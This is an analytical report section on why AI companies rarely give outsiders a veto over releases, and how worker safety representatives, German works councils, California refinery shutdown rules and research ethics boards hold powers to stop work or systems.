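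In November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Those employees have no vote on a release under either OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general or Anthropic's policy. The closest equivalent is a vote on one director, which Anthropic's staff get only if the nominating committee objects to the Trust's decision.

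Employees can exert a lot of pressure by threatening to leave, though they may use it against the people responsible for oversight. Stokel-Walker (2026) recalls in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid". The board had the legal power to do this, but employees revolted, investors pressed for his return, and he was back four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board.

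## Why companies rarely give outsiders a veto

Employees have some power over an AI company because it needs their work and they can threaten to leave. A rejected job applicant or a benefit claimant has nothing similar to withhold. A company could give such people a veto by contract, but most companies that involve them at all only consult them. In a statement quoted by the Ada Lovelace Institute, OpenAI suggested giving people affected by systems like ChatGPT "the ability to influence those systems' rules", which is a much weaker power than being able to refuse the system.

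People in the industry and their critics give several explanations for why companies rarely give outsiders a veto. A company loses money from a delay, while other people bear the harm of going ahead, and its rivals may not wait. Its directors have to keep control of the business, outsiders would need to see confidential or dangerous information, and an opponent could use a written objection in court. It may also be unclear who speaks for the people affected, or the company may get the trust it wants from a review that doesn't change its decisions. These explanations lead to different predictions, so evidence can partly distinguish between them. But most of that evidence comes from interviews, and too few companies have granted a veto to compare them with the rest.

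### What staff can block

A company's own specialists are already bound to keep its secrets and answer to its management, and there is no question about whom they represent. If confidentiality, accountability and representation were the main obstacles to giving outsiders a veto, companies should be fairly willing to give one to their own staff.

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) draws on interviews with 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. All of them worked on *responsible AI*, the industry's name for work on the fairness, safety and accountability of its systems, and 11 did so on top of their official jobs. Most commonly, their organisations acted only under outside pressure, such as bad press. In a separate workshop at a machine-learning conference, 13 small groups discussed an imaginary AI company. Several groups wanted employees, oversight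 committees, investors and board members to have a veto that no other consideration could overrule, but they did not include the people the system affects.

Ali and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff at technology companies. These staff generally lacked the authority to require changes before a launch, so they relied on persuasion. One rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" and told product teams that she was there to help them make a better product. A small minority described an internal veto, in which an early assessment could classify a product as a "sensitive use" and send it to a committee for approval.

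Software engineers had even less formal power. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, surveyed 115 of them in 2022 and interviewed 21. Their main options were to refuse a task, threaten to quit or quit. One engineer refused to make a rushed update to hospital software because he believed it would endanger patients. He told his manager to discipline or fire him, and management reconsidered. Another turned down a contract, and the company hired someone else. The participants had volunteered because they had ethical concerns, so the study can't show how common either outcome is.

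Newer research finds more formal procedures but little sign of a general power to stop a product. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published up to August 2025. It found that awareness of responsible AI had grown and work on it had become more routine, but practitioners often still lacked training and organisational support. Five of the nine researchers work at Microsoft Research, and most of the studies had American participants.

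For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in similar roles. The managers saw themselves as upholding standards that senior leaders had set, although engineers and ethics staff often describe them as gatekeepers. The managers could arrange a team review on their own initiative, but they needed incentives from the organisation to delay a product.

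Some staff might not use a veto if they had one. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports a 2024 survey of 421 developers in which 74 percent said they would build a tool that restricted certain human freedoms. More than half regretted the social impact of a project at their current company.

The interviews suggest that managers want to keep the decision to themselves mainly because of the launch date. Secrecy and doubts about representation can't explain why even a company's own ethics staff lack a veto.

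### Who pays for a delay

Ethics staff told Ali and colleagues that product teams were mostly agreeable until a recommendation threatened the schedule. Senior leaders set launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations. An intern at a company that depended on keeping users engaged had to look for proof that leaving the product alone would lose more money than slowing it down, but he never saw evidence that strong.

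If this explanation is right, companies should be more willing to stop when the harm would also hurt them. One engineer in Widder and colleagues' study described two cases that fit. He reported a fault in software that simulated construction cranes, when several crane accidents had been in the news. The company welcomed the report, investigated and found a data-entry error. On another project, he objected to a feature that rounded property coordinates and would have denied some people insurance. He suggested adding a "maybe" for properties near a boundary. The client said she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit. A crane accident could have damaged the company, while the loss from a wrong refusal would have fallen on a homeowner. The comparison is imperfect because the crane fault was a mistake and the rounding was intentional.

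When an AI system harms outsiders, bad publicity can hurt the company too, but perhaps not much. In *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023), an employee of a large AI company said that five years of critical headlines about the industry had not affected share prices or revenue.

Companies can reasonably worry about giving the final decision to people who would never have to answer for the benefits they prevented. An outside panel that loses nothing from a delay may reject a useful system over a small risk, just as a company that suffers none of the harm may launch a dangerous one.

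### Whether rivals would wait

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause alone, citing competition. The same month, the Pentagon demanded that it remove its prohibitions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon blacklisted it and told military contractors to stop doing business with it. Within hours the Pentagon had signed a deal with OpenAI, according to an opinion piece by Olivier Alais, a technology and human rights fellow at Harvard. OpenAI's terms apparently contained similar safeguards, so the episode is good evidence that a company that refuses can lose business to a rival, but weaker evidence that the rival will have lower standards.

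Sahoo and colleagues, who propose a veto over military uses of AI research, turn the argument about rivals into a small mathematical model. It begins with a chain of *n* organisations, such as universities, funders and contractors, that share responsibility for preventing a harmful use. Each holds an equal share, and the chance that they coordinate falls with every organisation added. The share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is

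ρ = α^(n−1) / n

where α is the chance of coordination for each additional organisation. Sahoo and colleagues set α at 0.95 and *n* at 6. Since 0.95^5 is about 0.77, dividing by six gives 0.13, or 13 percent.

Most of that drop comes from the division. Without it, the formula would give 77 percent. With it, the formula would give only 17 percent even if coordination were certain. It is hard to see why the formula divides, because six organisations that coordinate hold all the responsibility between them.

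The second part of the model is about competition. Each organisation chooses a level of restraint *r* between 0 and 1, while its competitors' average is *r̄*. With the default numbers, its payoff is

U = 0.8(1 − r)r̄ + 0.3r − 0.6r²

The first term is the advantage of being less restrained than one's rivals, the second is the prestige of acting ethically, and the third is the cost of restraint. An organisation does best where a little more restraint would neither raise nor lower its payoff, which is where 0.3 − 0.8r̄ − 1.2r = 0. If all the organisations choose the same level, *r̄* equals *r*, and

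r = 0.3 / (1.2 + 0.8) = 0.15

Rivalry accounts for only part of this low figure. Without the first term, restraint would rise to 0.3/1.2, or 0.25, still far from 1. With these numbers, the direct cost of restraint matters more than competition.

The payoffs also give competitors a reason to want a common rule. If a rule held everyone to the same *r* and the payoffs stayed as they are, each organisation would do best at an *r* of about 0.39, where it would get 0.22 instead of the 0.13 it gets when everyone chooses freely. A rule requiring complete restraint would leave each with −0.3, which is worse than no rule. On these assumptions, companies should welcome a moderate rule that binds everyone and resist a very strict one.

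Sahoo and colleagues' model assumes the benefit of a veto, so it does not show that a veto would work. When a veto exists, they set enforceable responsibility to 1 and restraint to whatever level the veto is supposed to enforce. They then multiply those two numbers by the amount of ethics documentation to get the share of harm prevented. With full documentation and no veto, the result is 0.13 × 0.15, or about 0.02, so harm falls from 100 to 98. With a veto set to enforce restraint of 0.9, harm falls to 10, which follows directly from the chosen value of 0.9. The model leaves out the possibility that a company replaces the panel or withholds data from it, or that the panel makes a mistake. Sahoo and colleagues call this a toy model, and it is best read as an illustration of why voluntary restraint might stay low.

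### Control, secrets and written objections

Directors' duties may explain why a company would keep an outsider's veto narrow, but they don't explain why it would grant none. Directors are responsible for running the company and can't simply hand that job to someone else. But they can bind the company on a defined question, as borrowers do when they agree not to sell certain assets without the lender's consent. A veto over one launch would leave directors in charge of everything else. OpenAI and Meta have both bound themselves on defined questions, OpenAI to its nonprofit's safety committee and Meta to its Oversight Board. OpenAI's case is weaker evidence because the nonprofit appoints the company's directors.

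Secrecy is a more serious obstacle. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many of those who declined cited non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers about intellectual property. One person told Groves and colleagues that even publishing how a company consulted the public might reveal commercially valuable information. If companies guard information about their review processes this closely, they will be even more wary of showing outsiders a product before launch.

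But how much an outsider needs to see depends on the decision. The panel in the invented city needed to know how often the software flagged honest claimants, which reveals little about how the software works. A panel deciding whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon might need details that would be dangerous to share. A company can partly address this by choosing reviewers who have security clearance or have signed confidentiality agreements, but that excludes most of the people the system affects.

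There is little direct evidence that companies avoid vetoes because they fear creating a legal record. One former ethics worker told Ali and colleagues that he left a company partly because he expected to find a problem near a launch and have to become a whistleblower without protection. He feared for his own position, but his account shows how awkward a known objection can be.

The legal argument is also a weak reason to prefer advice to a veto. In the invented city, the statistician writes the same letter whether the panel is advisory or has a veto. If the city launches the software anyway and it harms claimants, their lawyers can use the letter to show that the city knew of the risk. If the panel's refusal keeps the software off, there is no such harm to sue over. A company that fears a written record might avoid outside review altogether, but once it has invited a review, the same fear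 gives it some reason to obey the result.

### Who speaks for the people affected

Groves and colleagues interviewed 12 people between September 2022 and January 2023, nine of them from commercial AI laboratories. Public participation at the laboratories gave participants no decision-making power. It was expensive, no team was clearly responsible for it, and employees got little credit for it. Two interviewees said companies often brought in subject experts instead of members of the public. One interviewee remembered being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. The sample was small, and many interviewees were already interested in participation, so other laboratories may well have been doing less.

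Academic research showed a similar pattern. *Power and Public Participation in AI* (Corbett, Denton and Erete, 2023) applied Arnstein's ladder to recent work and found that most of it informed or consulted people without sharing control with them.

General-purpose models make it particularly hard to say who should hold a veto. One laboratory gathered members of the public to discuss the benefits and harms of AI models in general, but the discussion lacked focus and the laboratory saw no useful result. Interviewees found it easier to get clear answers about a specific product. In the invented city, the welfare department knows which claimants it scores and could let them elect representatives. A company whose chatbot has hundreds of millions of users has no list of everyone the chatbot affects, because some of them have never used it.

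Even when it is clear who is affected, the people chosen to represent them may not be typical of the group. Sharvari Bondre notes that educated, tech-savvy people often dominate participatory AI projects because they are easier to reach. Companies consult people despite this problem, but it matters more for a veto because an unrepresentative panel could block something that most of the affected group wants.

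Even supporters of a community veto find it hard to decide who should sit on the body that holds it. Sahoo and colleagues argue that affected communities should hold the veto themselves, but their sample charter for a university committee gives community representatives only two of the eight seats. The other members are three researchers, two ethicists or policy experts, and one lawyer. A veto takes five votes, so the community representatives could start a case but would still be one vote short of a veto if both ethicists or policy experts joined them.

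### Trust without a changed decision

A company may be able to look accountable without giving up a decision. Organisational sociologists call a gap between an organisation's stated policies and what it does *decoupling*. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes an organisation that had a well-structured review process, training materials and a supportive governance team, but most practitioners ignored the review process or dismissed the concerns it raised. One data scientist skipped the fairness and validation sections of a design template and filled in only what helped with her immediate task. When the researchers asked about another project, they were immediately told that "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project".

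That case shows that a review can exist without affecting decisions, but not that anyone designed it to win trust. The governance team seems to have been trying hard. Some of Groves and colleagues' interviewees were more suspicious of their employers, and one worried that companies used the public's knowledge as a "marketing veneer". Whatever the motive, the appearance of accountability can substitute for a veto only while people can't easily tell the two apart. Outsiders may struggle to see the difference, since Corbett and colleagues found that even academic papers often obscured how much power participants had.

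### If every competitor faced the same rule

A law forbidding every company to launch a certain kind of AI system without an outside body's consent would greatly weaken the argument about rivals, provided it also covered foreign companies selling in the same market. Directors would have no conflict with their duties, because they would be obeying the law. Ethics staff who spoke to Ali and colleagues agreed that regulation would make company leaders take ethics work more seriously, especially if it carried financial penalties, though some feared rules that suited every company badly. One of Groves and colleagues' interviewees expected companies to start looking for ways around any new rule.

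Reviews would still cause delays, which would hurt customers as well as companies. Sahoo and colleagues expect a review to take 30 to 60 days, which they consider modest for research that lasts years. That wait would be much more disruptive for a company that updates its product every month. The company might get consent for a range of updates in advance, but then someone would have to decide which changes were large enough to need a new review.

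Dangerous information would be just as dangerous under a common rule, and the users of a general-purpose model would be just as hard to represent. These are the companies' best reasons for caution because they don't depend on anyone's profits. They are stronger objections to a veto for the general public than to one for a qualified outside body, and they have little force against a veto over a system with a known purpose and a known group of affected people, such as the welfare department's software.

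### Public agencies

Public agencies offer a partial test of these explanations because they usually have no competitors or shareholders. A few of the engineers in Widder and colleagues' study thought it was easier to resolve ethical concerns at government agencies and nonprofits. One at a public university said his team wanted to serve the taxpayers who funded its work. But another academic described pressure to publish, so removing the profit motive does not remove every bad incentive.

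Amsterdam kept the final decision about its welfare algorithm even though it doesn't compete with other cities for claimants, so competition can't explain its choice. Agencies have budgets and deadlines, as companies do, and officials may also believe that elected politicians should make the decision.

US federal agencies have had firmer rules on their own use of AI than most companies, partly because the rules come from outside the agency. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, issued memorandum M-25-21. It required agencies to apply minimum safeguards, including testing and impact assessments, to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that play a main part in decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had to stop using any high-impact system that didn't comply.

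The memorandum also let an agency's chief AI officer waive a safeguard in writing if the officer found that it would increase risk overall or seriously impede the agency's critical operations. The agency had to report the waiver to the budget office. A federal welfare agency could keep an untested scoring system running if its own official found that testing would seriously disrupt critical work, and claimants would have no vote on the waiver.

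## Workers' powers to halt dangerous work and workplace AI

Labour law in many countries lets employees refuse or halt some kinds of work without the employer's permission. Employees include the caseworkers who use a welfare agency's scoring software, but not the benefit claimants, who have no vote on whether the agency keeps it. The weakest of these powers lets one person withdraw from a task. Stronger ones let an operator shut down part of a refinery, or let an elected representative stop a job for everyone doing it. Lawmakers wrote most of these powers for hazards such as falls, fires and toxic gas, so they are poorly suited to software that sets targets or ranks staff. German works councils have a more suitable power, because an employer needs their agreement, or an arbitration board's decision, before it introduces software that can monitor employees.

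### Refusing a task

In 1974, a wire-mesh screen hung about 20 feet above the floor of a Whirlpool appliance factory in Ohio to catch parts that fell from overhead conveyors. Maintenance workers had to clear it. Several had fallen partly through the mesh, and on June 28 one fell to his death. Whirlpool made some repairs and ordered staff to keep off the screen. Two maintenance workers, Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell, still thought it was unsafe. They complained to a superintendent, pointed out the dangerous areas to their foreman, and asked the plant's safety director how to contact the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). The next night, the foreman told them to work on an old section of the screen, apparently against the company's own order. They refused. The company made them clock out, which cost them six hours' pay, and put written reprimands in their files.

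In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), the US Supreme Court unanimously upheld a Labor Department regulation that protects employees who refuse dangerous work. The employee must act in good faith and have no reasonable alternative. A reasonable person in the same position would have to see a real danger of death or serious injury and too little time to remove it through normal enforcement. Where possible, the employee must also have asked the employer to fix the problem first. According to OSHA's *Workers' Right to Refuse Dangerous Work*, much the same conditions apply today, and employees should not leave a worksite merely because they have filed a complaint.

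The regulation protects workers from punishment but gives them no control over the plant. Deemer and Cornwell could stay off the screen, but they couldn't make Whirlpool repair it or prevent the company from asking someone else to go up. The regulation also doesn't require employers to pay workers for the time they refuse to work. When Congress wrote the safety law, it considered and rejected both a right to "strike with pay" and a power for the Labor Department to shut down part of a plant temporarily.

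Official enforcement would have come too late to help the two men. After the fatal fall, the Labor Department cited Whirlpool, ordered it to remove the hazard immediately and proposed a $600 penalty. But an employer that contests a citation in good faith doesn't have to comply until the proceedings end. Nearly five years after the accident, a review commission upheld the citation and gave Whirlpool another six months to remove the hazard. Suspensive effect helped the company here, because the repair order was on hold while the screen stayed in place.

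Swedish law puts more weight on the worker's own judgement. As the doctors' union Läkarförbundet (2020) explains, an employee who finds that work poses an immediate and serious danger to life or health must quickly tell the employer or a safety representative. The employee can then leave the work undone while waiting for an answer and is not liable for any resulting damage. The assessment starts from how the employee saw the danger.

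A warehouse worker could use either country's rule to stay away from a robot that keeps hitting people. Neither rule would cover a caseworker who thinks a scoring system treats claimants unfairly, because the software doesn't threaten the caseworker's life. Engineers at AI laboratories who think a model endangers the public but not themselves would be excluded for the same reason.

### Shutting down a refinery unit

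In 2012, a fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, endangered 19 workers, and 15,000 residents sought medical attention. In 2017 the state adopted a stricter safety rule for refineries. The text published by the California Department of Industrial Relations requires refineries to have procedures that guarantee three powers:

- Any employee may refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious physical harm.
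- Any employee may recommend a partial or complete shutdown to the operator in charge of a unit, based on a "process safety hazard".
- The qualified operator in charge of the unit may order that shutdown.

The first two powers extend to contractors' employees. A contractor's welder who notices a leak can refuse to continue and can recommend a shutdown, but the operator decides whether to order one. This is still much stronger than the American right to refuse, because the operator can stop the process itself without waiting until someone faces imminent death. It also leaves the decision to someone who knows the equipment. An abrupt shutdown can itself be dangerous, which may be why the rule doesn't let everyone order one.

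The rule also requires the refinery to complete a safety review after a partial or unplanned shutdown, before it puts highly hazardous materials back into the process. The review must confirm that repairs match the design, the equipment works, and safe operating and emergency procedures are in place. An experienced operating employee who currently works in the unit must take part as the employees' representative. Perez found no comparably complete account of stopping and restarting in any of the forty AI governance instruments.

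California also bars employers from firing or laying off someone for refusing work that would breach safety standards and create a real and apparent hazard to that person or a colleague, according to the California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *Refinery and chemical plants* (2026). A worker who loses a job this way can sue for lost wages.

The refinery rule has been less secure than it appears. An oil-industry association challenged it in two lawsuits in 2019, and in a 2024 settlement the regulators agreed to propose changes. One would let a refinery meet its duty to involve employees in safety reviews by giving them notice and considering their comments. The review could go ahead even if the workers had not chosen a representative. In April 2026, the Senate committee considered SB 966, a bill to write the 2017 provisions on participation and stopping work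 into statute, where regulators could not weaken them.

The dispute is partly about whether participation gives workers any power. In the United Steelworkers (USW) article *California Regulators Fine Refiners for Not Involving Workers in Process Safety Management*, a Houston lawyer says refiners must let workers review and comment on proposals but don't have to listen to the comments. The union thinks the rule requires management to develop safety plans with workers. Even under the lawyer's reading, a refinery would still have to obey its operator's shutdown order.

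### Safety representatives

In Sweden, an elected safety representative can stop work that poses a serious and immediate danger to an employee or a hired worker. The stop applies to everyone doing that work. The Swedish Work Environment Authority's *Suspension of work by safety representatives* describes the procedure. The representative tells the employer, orally or in writing, that the work must stop, and keeps a written record of the reasons. If the employer agrees that there is a danger, it fixes the problem, and work resumes when the representative agrees that it is safe, without anyone having to contact the authority.

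If the employer disagrees, it has to call the authority. An inspector normally visits the same day or the next, though the authority sometimes decides by telephone. It can prohibit the work or let it resume immediately. Either side then has three weeks to appeal to an administrative court. The work stays halted until the authority decides, so the employer has a reason to call quickly, and the representative can't keep a mistaken stop going for long.

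Arbetsmiljöverket's brochure *Skyddsombud* notes that a representative can also stop solitary work even when the danger is not imminent. Under Swedish law, representatives are not liable for losses a stop causes, and employers may not penalise them for doing their job.

Norway's Working Environment Act similarly lets a representative halt work if they believe employees' lives or health are in immediate danger and there is no other way to avert the danger. The labour inspectorate then decides whether work may continue. In most Australian states, a trained health and safety representative can direct workers to stop when they face a serious risk from an immediate or imminent hazard. The representative must first consult the employer unless the danger is too urgent, and either side can ask the regulator to send an inspector. Australian law defines health to include psychological health, which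 in principle makes this power easier to use against software that sets an excessive pace of work, but the risk must still be serious and the hazard immediate or imminent.

Employers have asked the Swedish authority more than 1,000 times to lift a stop, according to Aktuellt i Politiken's *Över 1 000 strider om skyddsombudsstopp*, published in October 2026. This total excludes stops that employers accepted. It also doesn't show how often inspectors agreed with the representative, so it can't be used to judge whether representatives use the power too readily. Disputes seem uncommon for any one representative, since TCO, one of Sweden's three union confederations, alone had 24,787 representatives, according to Arbetsmiljöverket's *Återrapportering regeringsuppdrag skyddsombud* (2024).

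A power to stop work is of little use at a workplace the representative can't enter. Sweden has about 1,500 regional representatives, who cover workplaces without a local representative. Daver (2026), in *IF Metall backar om portade skyddsombud*, reports that they may visit only where the union has a member and there is no safety committee. Three government inquiries since 2007 have supported wider access, but parliament has repeatedly voted it down. Unions say that more employers are keeping regional representatives out by pointing to a central safety committee. A ruling reported by Lund (2026), in *Fler arbetsgivare rundar regionala skyddsombud*, establishes that having a central committee should not be enough to keep them out.

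Representatives may also struggle to get the information they need. In October 2026, Sweden's Labour Court let an employer withhold the names of employees it required to provide a doctor's certificate from their first day of sickness. The court reasoned that a representative's job doesn't include representing individual workers, so representatives don't need information about individuals. Three of the seven judges dissented. The legal scholar Johan Holm points out in *AD-domen* (Lund, 2026) that it is often hard to tell whether a problem concerns one employee or the whole workplace. Representatives can still support an employee who consents, but without the names they may not know whom to ask.

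The ruling did not concern AI, but it could matter for software that manages people. Suppose a scheduling system gives a few warehouse workers too little rest between shifts. A representative who asks for their names might get the same answer, even though the names could reveal a fault in how the system treats everyone on part-time contracts.

### The Millennium health record

At first glance, a safety representative seems to have stopped a digital system at hospitals in western Sweden. In November 2024, the Västra Götaland region introduced Millennium, a health-record system from the American company Oracle, at the hospital group SÄS. Months earlier, the doctors' union had asked the hospital to introduce it one unit at a time or test it in full first, for example on emergency care. Västra Götalands läkarförening's *Verksamhetsberättelse för Sektion SÄS 2024* (2025), the local union's annual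 report, records that these requests achieved nothing.

On November 13, during the launch, the doctors' chief safety representative formally requested early action on working conditions. This was a weaker step than ordering people to stop work, and it didn't itself switch anything off. According to Norstedts Juridik's *Det är krig säger chefen till skyddsombudet*, such a request obliges the employer to reply without delay and then to investigate or act within a reasonable time. If the employer doesn't, the representative has standing to ask the regulator to consider an order or a prohibition.

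Västra Götalandsregionen soon halted the launch. The region reports that it signed an agreement with Oracle in February 2025 to cover the pause, and that the consultancy KPMG later criticised the launch and the factors behind it. The doctors had meanwhile gathered examples and screenshots from their members and sent reports to politicians and the media, in what Västra Götalands läkarförening's *Verksamhetsberättelse Sektion SÄS 2025* (2026) describes as an extensive campaign. Their evidence may well have helped keep the system off, but the decision to pause was the region's.

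The limits of the stronger power may explain why the doctors' representative made a request. A safety representative's stop protects the people doing the work, but a faulty health record mainly endangers patients. Staff may also suffer from stress and long hours, but these usually build up over days or weeks. A stop also applies to work, so doctors who halted everything that depended on Millennium might have had to halt care as well, unless the hospital could go back to its old records.

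### German works councils

In Germany, employees can have a say before the software is running, through a works council that they elect at their workplace and that is legally separate from a trade union. On some subjects the council has *co-determination*, meaning the employer may not introduce a measure until the council agrees. Section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act gives it this right over the introduction and use of technical devices "designed" to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The German courts have long read this to include any device capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends.

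Suppose a parcel company wants software that drafts replies to customers' complaints. The software also records who sent each reply and how long it took. The company says it has no interest in those records, but it could use them to compare employees, so it needs the works council's agreement. The two sides might agree to a contract that allows the software, requires the records to be deleted after a week and bars managers from using them in appraisals.

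If they can't agree, either side can take the matter to a *conciliation board*. The board has equal numbers of members from each side and a neutral chair, whom a court appoints if the two sides can't settle on one. The members first vote without the chair. If there is no majority, they discuss the matter again and the chair votes too. The board's decision takes the place of an agreement, so the board can let the company introduce the software over the council's objection, usually with conditions. A labour court can review the decision, but it won't substitute its own preferences for the board's.

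If the company launches the software while the talks are still going on, the works council can ask a labour court for an injunction, and for an interim order if the matter is urgent. The Federal Labour Court recognised this right in 1994. The council has to show that the company needed its agreement and went ahead without it, but doesn't have to prove that the software has harmed anyone.

A board can overrule the council's veto, but the software should stay off until there is an agreement or a decision. Much of the veto's value comes from this delay, which gives a company in a hurry a good reason to accept limits on monitoring. The works council therefore has the same kind of bargaining power as the invented city's panel with a veto, but over a narrower subject. It can negotiate over what the software records about employees, but this right doesn't give it a say in whether the drafted replies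 treat customers fairly.

Works councils may lack the expertise to tell what a system can record. Since 2021, the act has presumed that a council needs an outside expert when it has to assess the use of AI, so the employer can't dispute the need for one. The council and the employer still have to agree on the expert and the cost.

A works council's power to stop an AI tool can depend on how the employer sets it up, as a Hamburg labour court's ruling showed in January 2024. A company had let staff use ChatGPT for work through their own private accounts and had issued guidelines for its use. The works council asked the court to stop this. The court refused because the employer had no access to the accounts and could not see who had used the chatbot, when or for what. OpenAI might hold such information, but that didn't let the employer monitor anyone.

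The reasoning would probably not protect an employer that bought company accounts and could see how much each person used them. It also creates an awkward incentive, because a company can avoid the veto by leaving employees to use their own accounts, though it then has less control over what confidential information they type in. The council's right protects employees from surveillance by their employer, so a tool can raise other serious concerns without giving the council a veto.

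### Laws written for workplace AI

New South Wales has added rules on *digital work systems*, which include algorithms, AI and online platforms, to its workplace safety law. A business must ensure that allocating work through such a system doesn't put workers' health or safety at risk, including by considering whether it creates excessive workloads or unreasonable monitoring. Union officials with a permit to enter workplaces can require access to a system when they suspect a breach. These rules make it easier to find out what the software is doing, which Swedish representatives may struggle to do. But inspecting a system doesn't give a union official the power to switch it off. A stop would still have to come under the general safety law, from a regulator or a representative who can show a serious and immediate risk.

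Workers in the European Union have several protections, but most concern information or individual decisions. As OnLabor's *Regulating AI in the Employment Relationship in the European Union* (2026) explains, data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with significant effects. In 2023, the EU's top court held that a decision can count as automated even if a human formally makes it. An employer would therefore probably break the law if it dismissed people on an algorithm's recommendation and a manager merely signed the letters. The AI Act treats most AI that carries out an employer's functions as high-risk, but the resulting duties fall mainly on the companies that supply the systems.

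The Platform Work Directive goes further for people who work through apps, such as delivery riders, by giving them rights to information, an explanation and human review of automated decisions. It doesn't give those rights to someone in an ordinary warehouse whose shifts are set by similar software. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) argues that a system can comply with data protection law and still impose unreasonable targets or unfair schedules.

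The European Commission's planned Quality Jobs Act could fill part of this gap. At the end of November 2026, Commission executive vice-president Roxana Mînzatu hoped the Commission would adopt the act, with a chapter on algorithmic management, in early December. This would only be a proposal, which the European Parliament and the member states would still have to agree to. Aloisi and De Stefano want the act to include collective bargaining over how employers design and introduce algorithmic management systems, and a duty to suspend harmful ones. That duty would bind employers, but its value to workers would depend on who could enforce it and whether the system kept running during a dispute.

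These questions affect many workplaces. In an EU survey published in October, 42 percent of small and medium-sized companies and somewhat larger "mid-caps" used AI or algorithmic management, and 36 percent named performance monitoring among their current uses.

### Whether workers' vetoes slow adoption

Employers can reasonably object that these rights delay useful technology. A works council could hold up software that most employees would like, and a conciliation board may take months to settle the dispute, while rivals in other countries may not need anyone's consent. A safety representative who misjudges a danger can stop production for a day, and the employer can't recover the loss from the representative.

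The size of this problem depends on the procedure. In Sweden, the quick inspection limits the harm from a mistaken stop. A German conciliation board has no comparable timetable, so the objection is stronger there, especially for software that changes every few weeks.

There is some evidence that involving workers doesn't have to reduce productivity. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consulting workers preserved the productivity gains from the technology and improved job quality. But three firms are a small sample, and German employers are used to negotiating with works councils, so the result may not hold elsewhere. The experiment tested consultation, so it doesn't show what happens when workers can refuse, although an employer that consults well may face fewer refusals.

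The Millennium launch suggests that overriding objections can also cause delays. The doctors asked for a staged introduction or a full test, either of which would have taken longer at the start. The hospital did neither, and the region then had to pause the whole system for months. Nobody can know whether a test would have found the faults in time, but the fast launch did not get the hospital a working system any sooner.

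### People without a workplace representative

Contractors' rights vary by jurisdiction. California's refinery rule gives contractors' employees the same powers as the refinery's own employees to refuse dangerous work and recommend a shutdown. In Sweden, a safety representative can stop dangerous work by hired-in staff. In Germany, self-employed contractors generally can't vote for the works council, even if they use the same software as employees.

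Job applicants have even less influence. A German employer needs the works council's agreement to its guidelines for choosing recruits, including guidelines that AI has drawn up. But only people who already work there elect the council, and they may care more about who joins their team than about whether the software treated the other applicants fairly. A rejected applicant who suspects discrimination would have to complain to a regulator or sue.

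Customers, patients and benefit claimants have no vote in a works council, and their interests can conflict with employees' interests. Caseworkers might welcome scoring software that halves their paperwork even if it flags many honest claimants. They might also oppose accurate software because it records how long they spend on each file. If the caseworkers' council won limits on those records, the department could switch the software on without lowering the rate at which it wrongly flags claimants.

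## Independent reviewers whose approval is required

In the United States, a *research ethics board* usually has to approve a medical study before researchers can enrol anyone. The main federal rules, in part 46 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations (45 CFR 46), apply when the government conducts or funds research on people. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has similar rules for trials of drugs and medical devices, and both sets of rules give the board a veto.

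AI has a growing number of outside reviewers, but few of them can stop a system by withholding approval. Some test a model before its release and others assess a company's safety measures, but in most cases the company may go ahead whatever they find.

### Research ethics boards

A board can approve a study, require changes or refuse it. If it refuses, it must give its reasons in writing and let the researcher respond. It can also suspend or end a study if the researchers break its conditions or participants suffer unexpected serious harm. University officials may cancel a study that the board has approved, but they may not approve one that it has refused. In the invented city, a rule like this would let the head of the welfare department abandon software that the panel had accepted, but not launch software it had turned down.

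A board needs at least five members. At least one must have no tie to the institution, personally or through close family, and at least one must have mainly non-scientific interests, though the same person can meet both requirements. A study needs approval from a majority of the members present, so the outsider can question it but can't block it alone. On a board of ten, the other nine may all work for the university that wants the research done.

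Boards rarely refuse a study outright. Much more often they hold it until the researchers rewrite the consent form or drop a risky procedure. The federal rules don't require boards to publish their decisions, so outsiders can't easily compare how strict the boards are. A low refusal rate could mean that a board approves almost anything, or that researchers fix the obvious problems before they apply because they know the board can say no.

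Critics object that institutions choose and pay their own boards. Some studies go to commercial boards, which charge a fee. A company that dislikes one board's decisions can hire another next time. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, invented a company and asked three commercial boards to approve a trial of a fake surgical gel. Two refused and one approved it. So commercial boards do sometimes refuse paying customers, but a company that can try several boards needs approval from only one.

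Under the rules, boards are also supposed to focus on the people taking part in the study and not weigh the long-range effects of applying what the researchers learn. A board reviewing research on welfare-fraud software would consider the claimants whose records the researchers used, but not those the finished software might score. Many experiments that companies run on their own products need no approval. In 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of nearly 690,000 users to study their emotions, and researchers at Cornell University helped write up the results. Cornell's board decided that it didn't have to review the experiment because Facebook had run it for its own purposes.

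### Data monitoring committees

In many large drug trials, the doctors and the *sponsor* (the company or institution responsible for the trial) don't know which treatment is doing better until the end, because knowing could bias how they run it. A *data monitoring committee*, a small group of specialists and statisticians, sees the results as they accumulate. If patients on the new drug are dying more often, the committee can recommend stopping the trial, but the sponsor usually decides.

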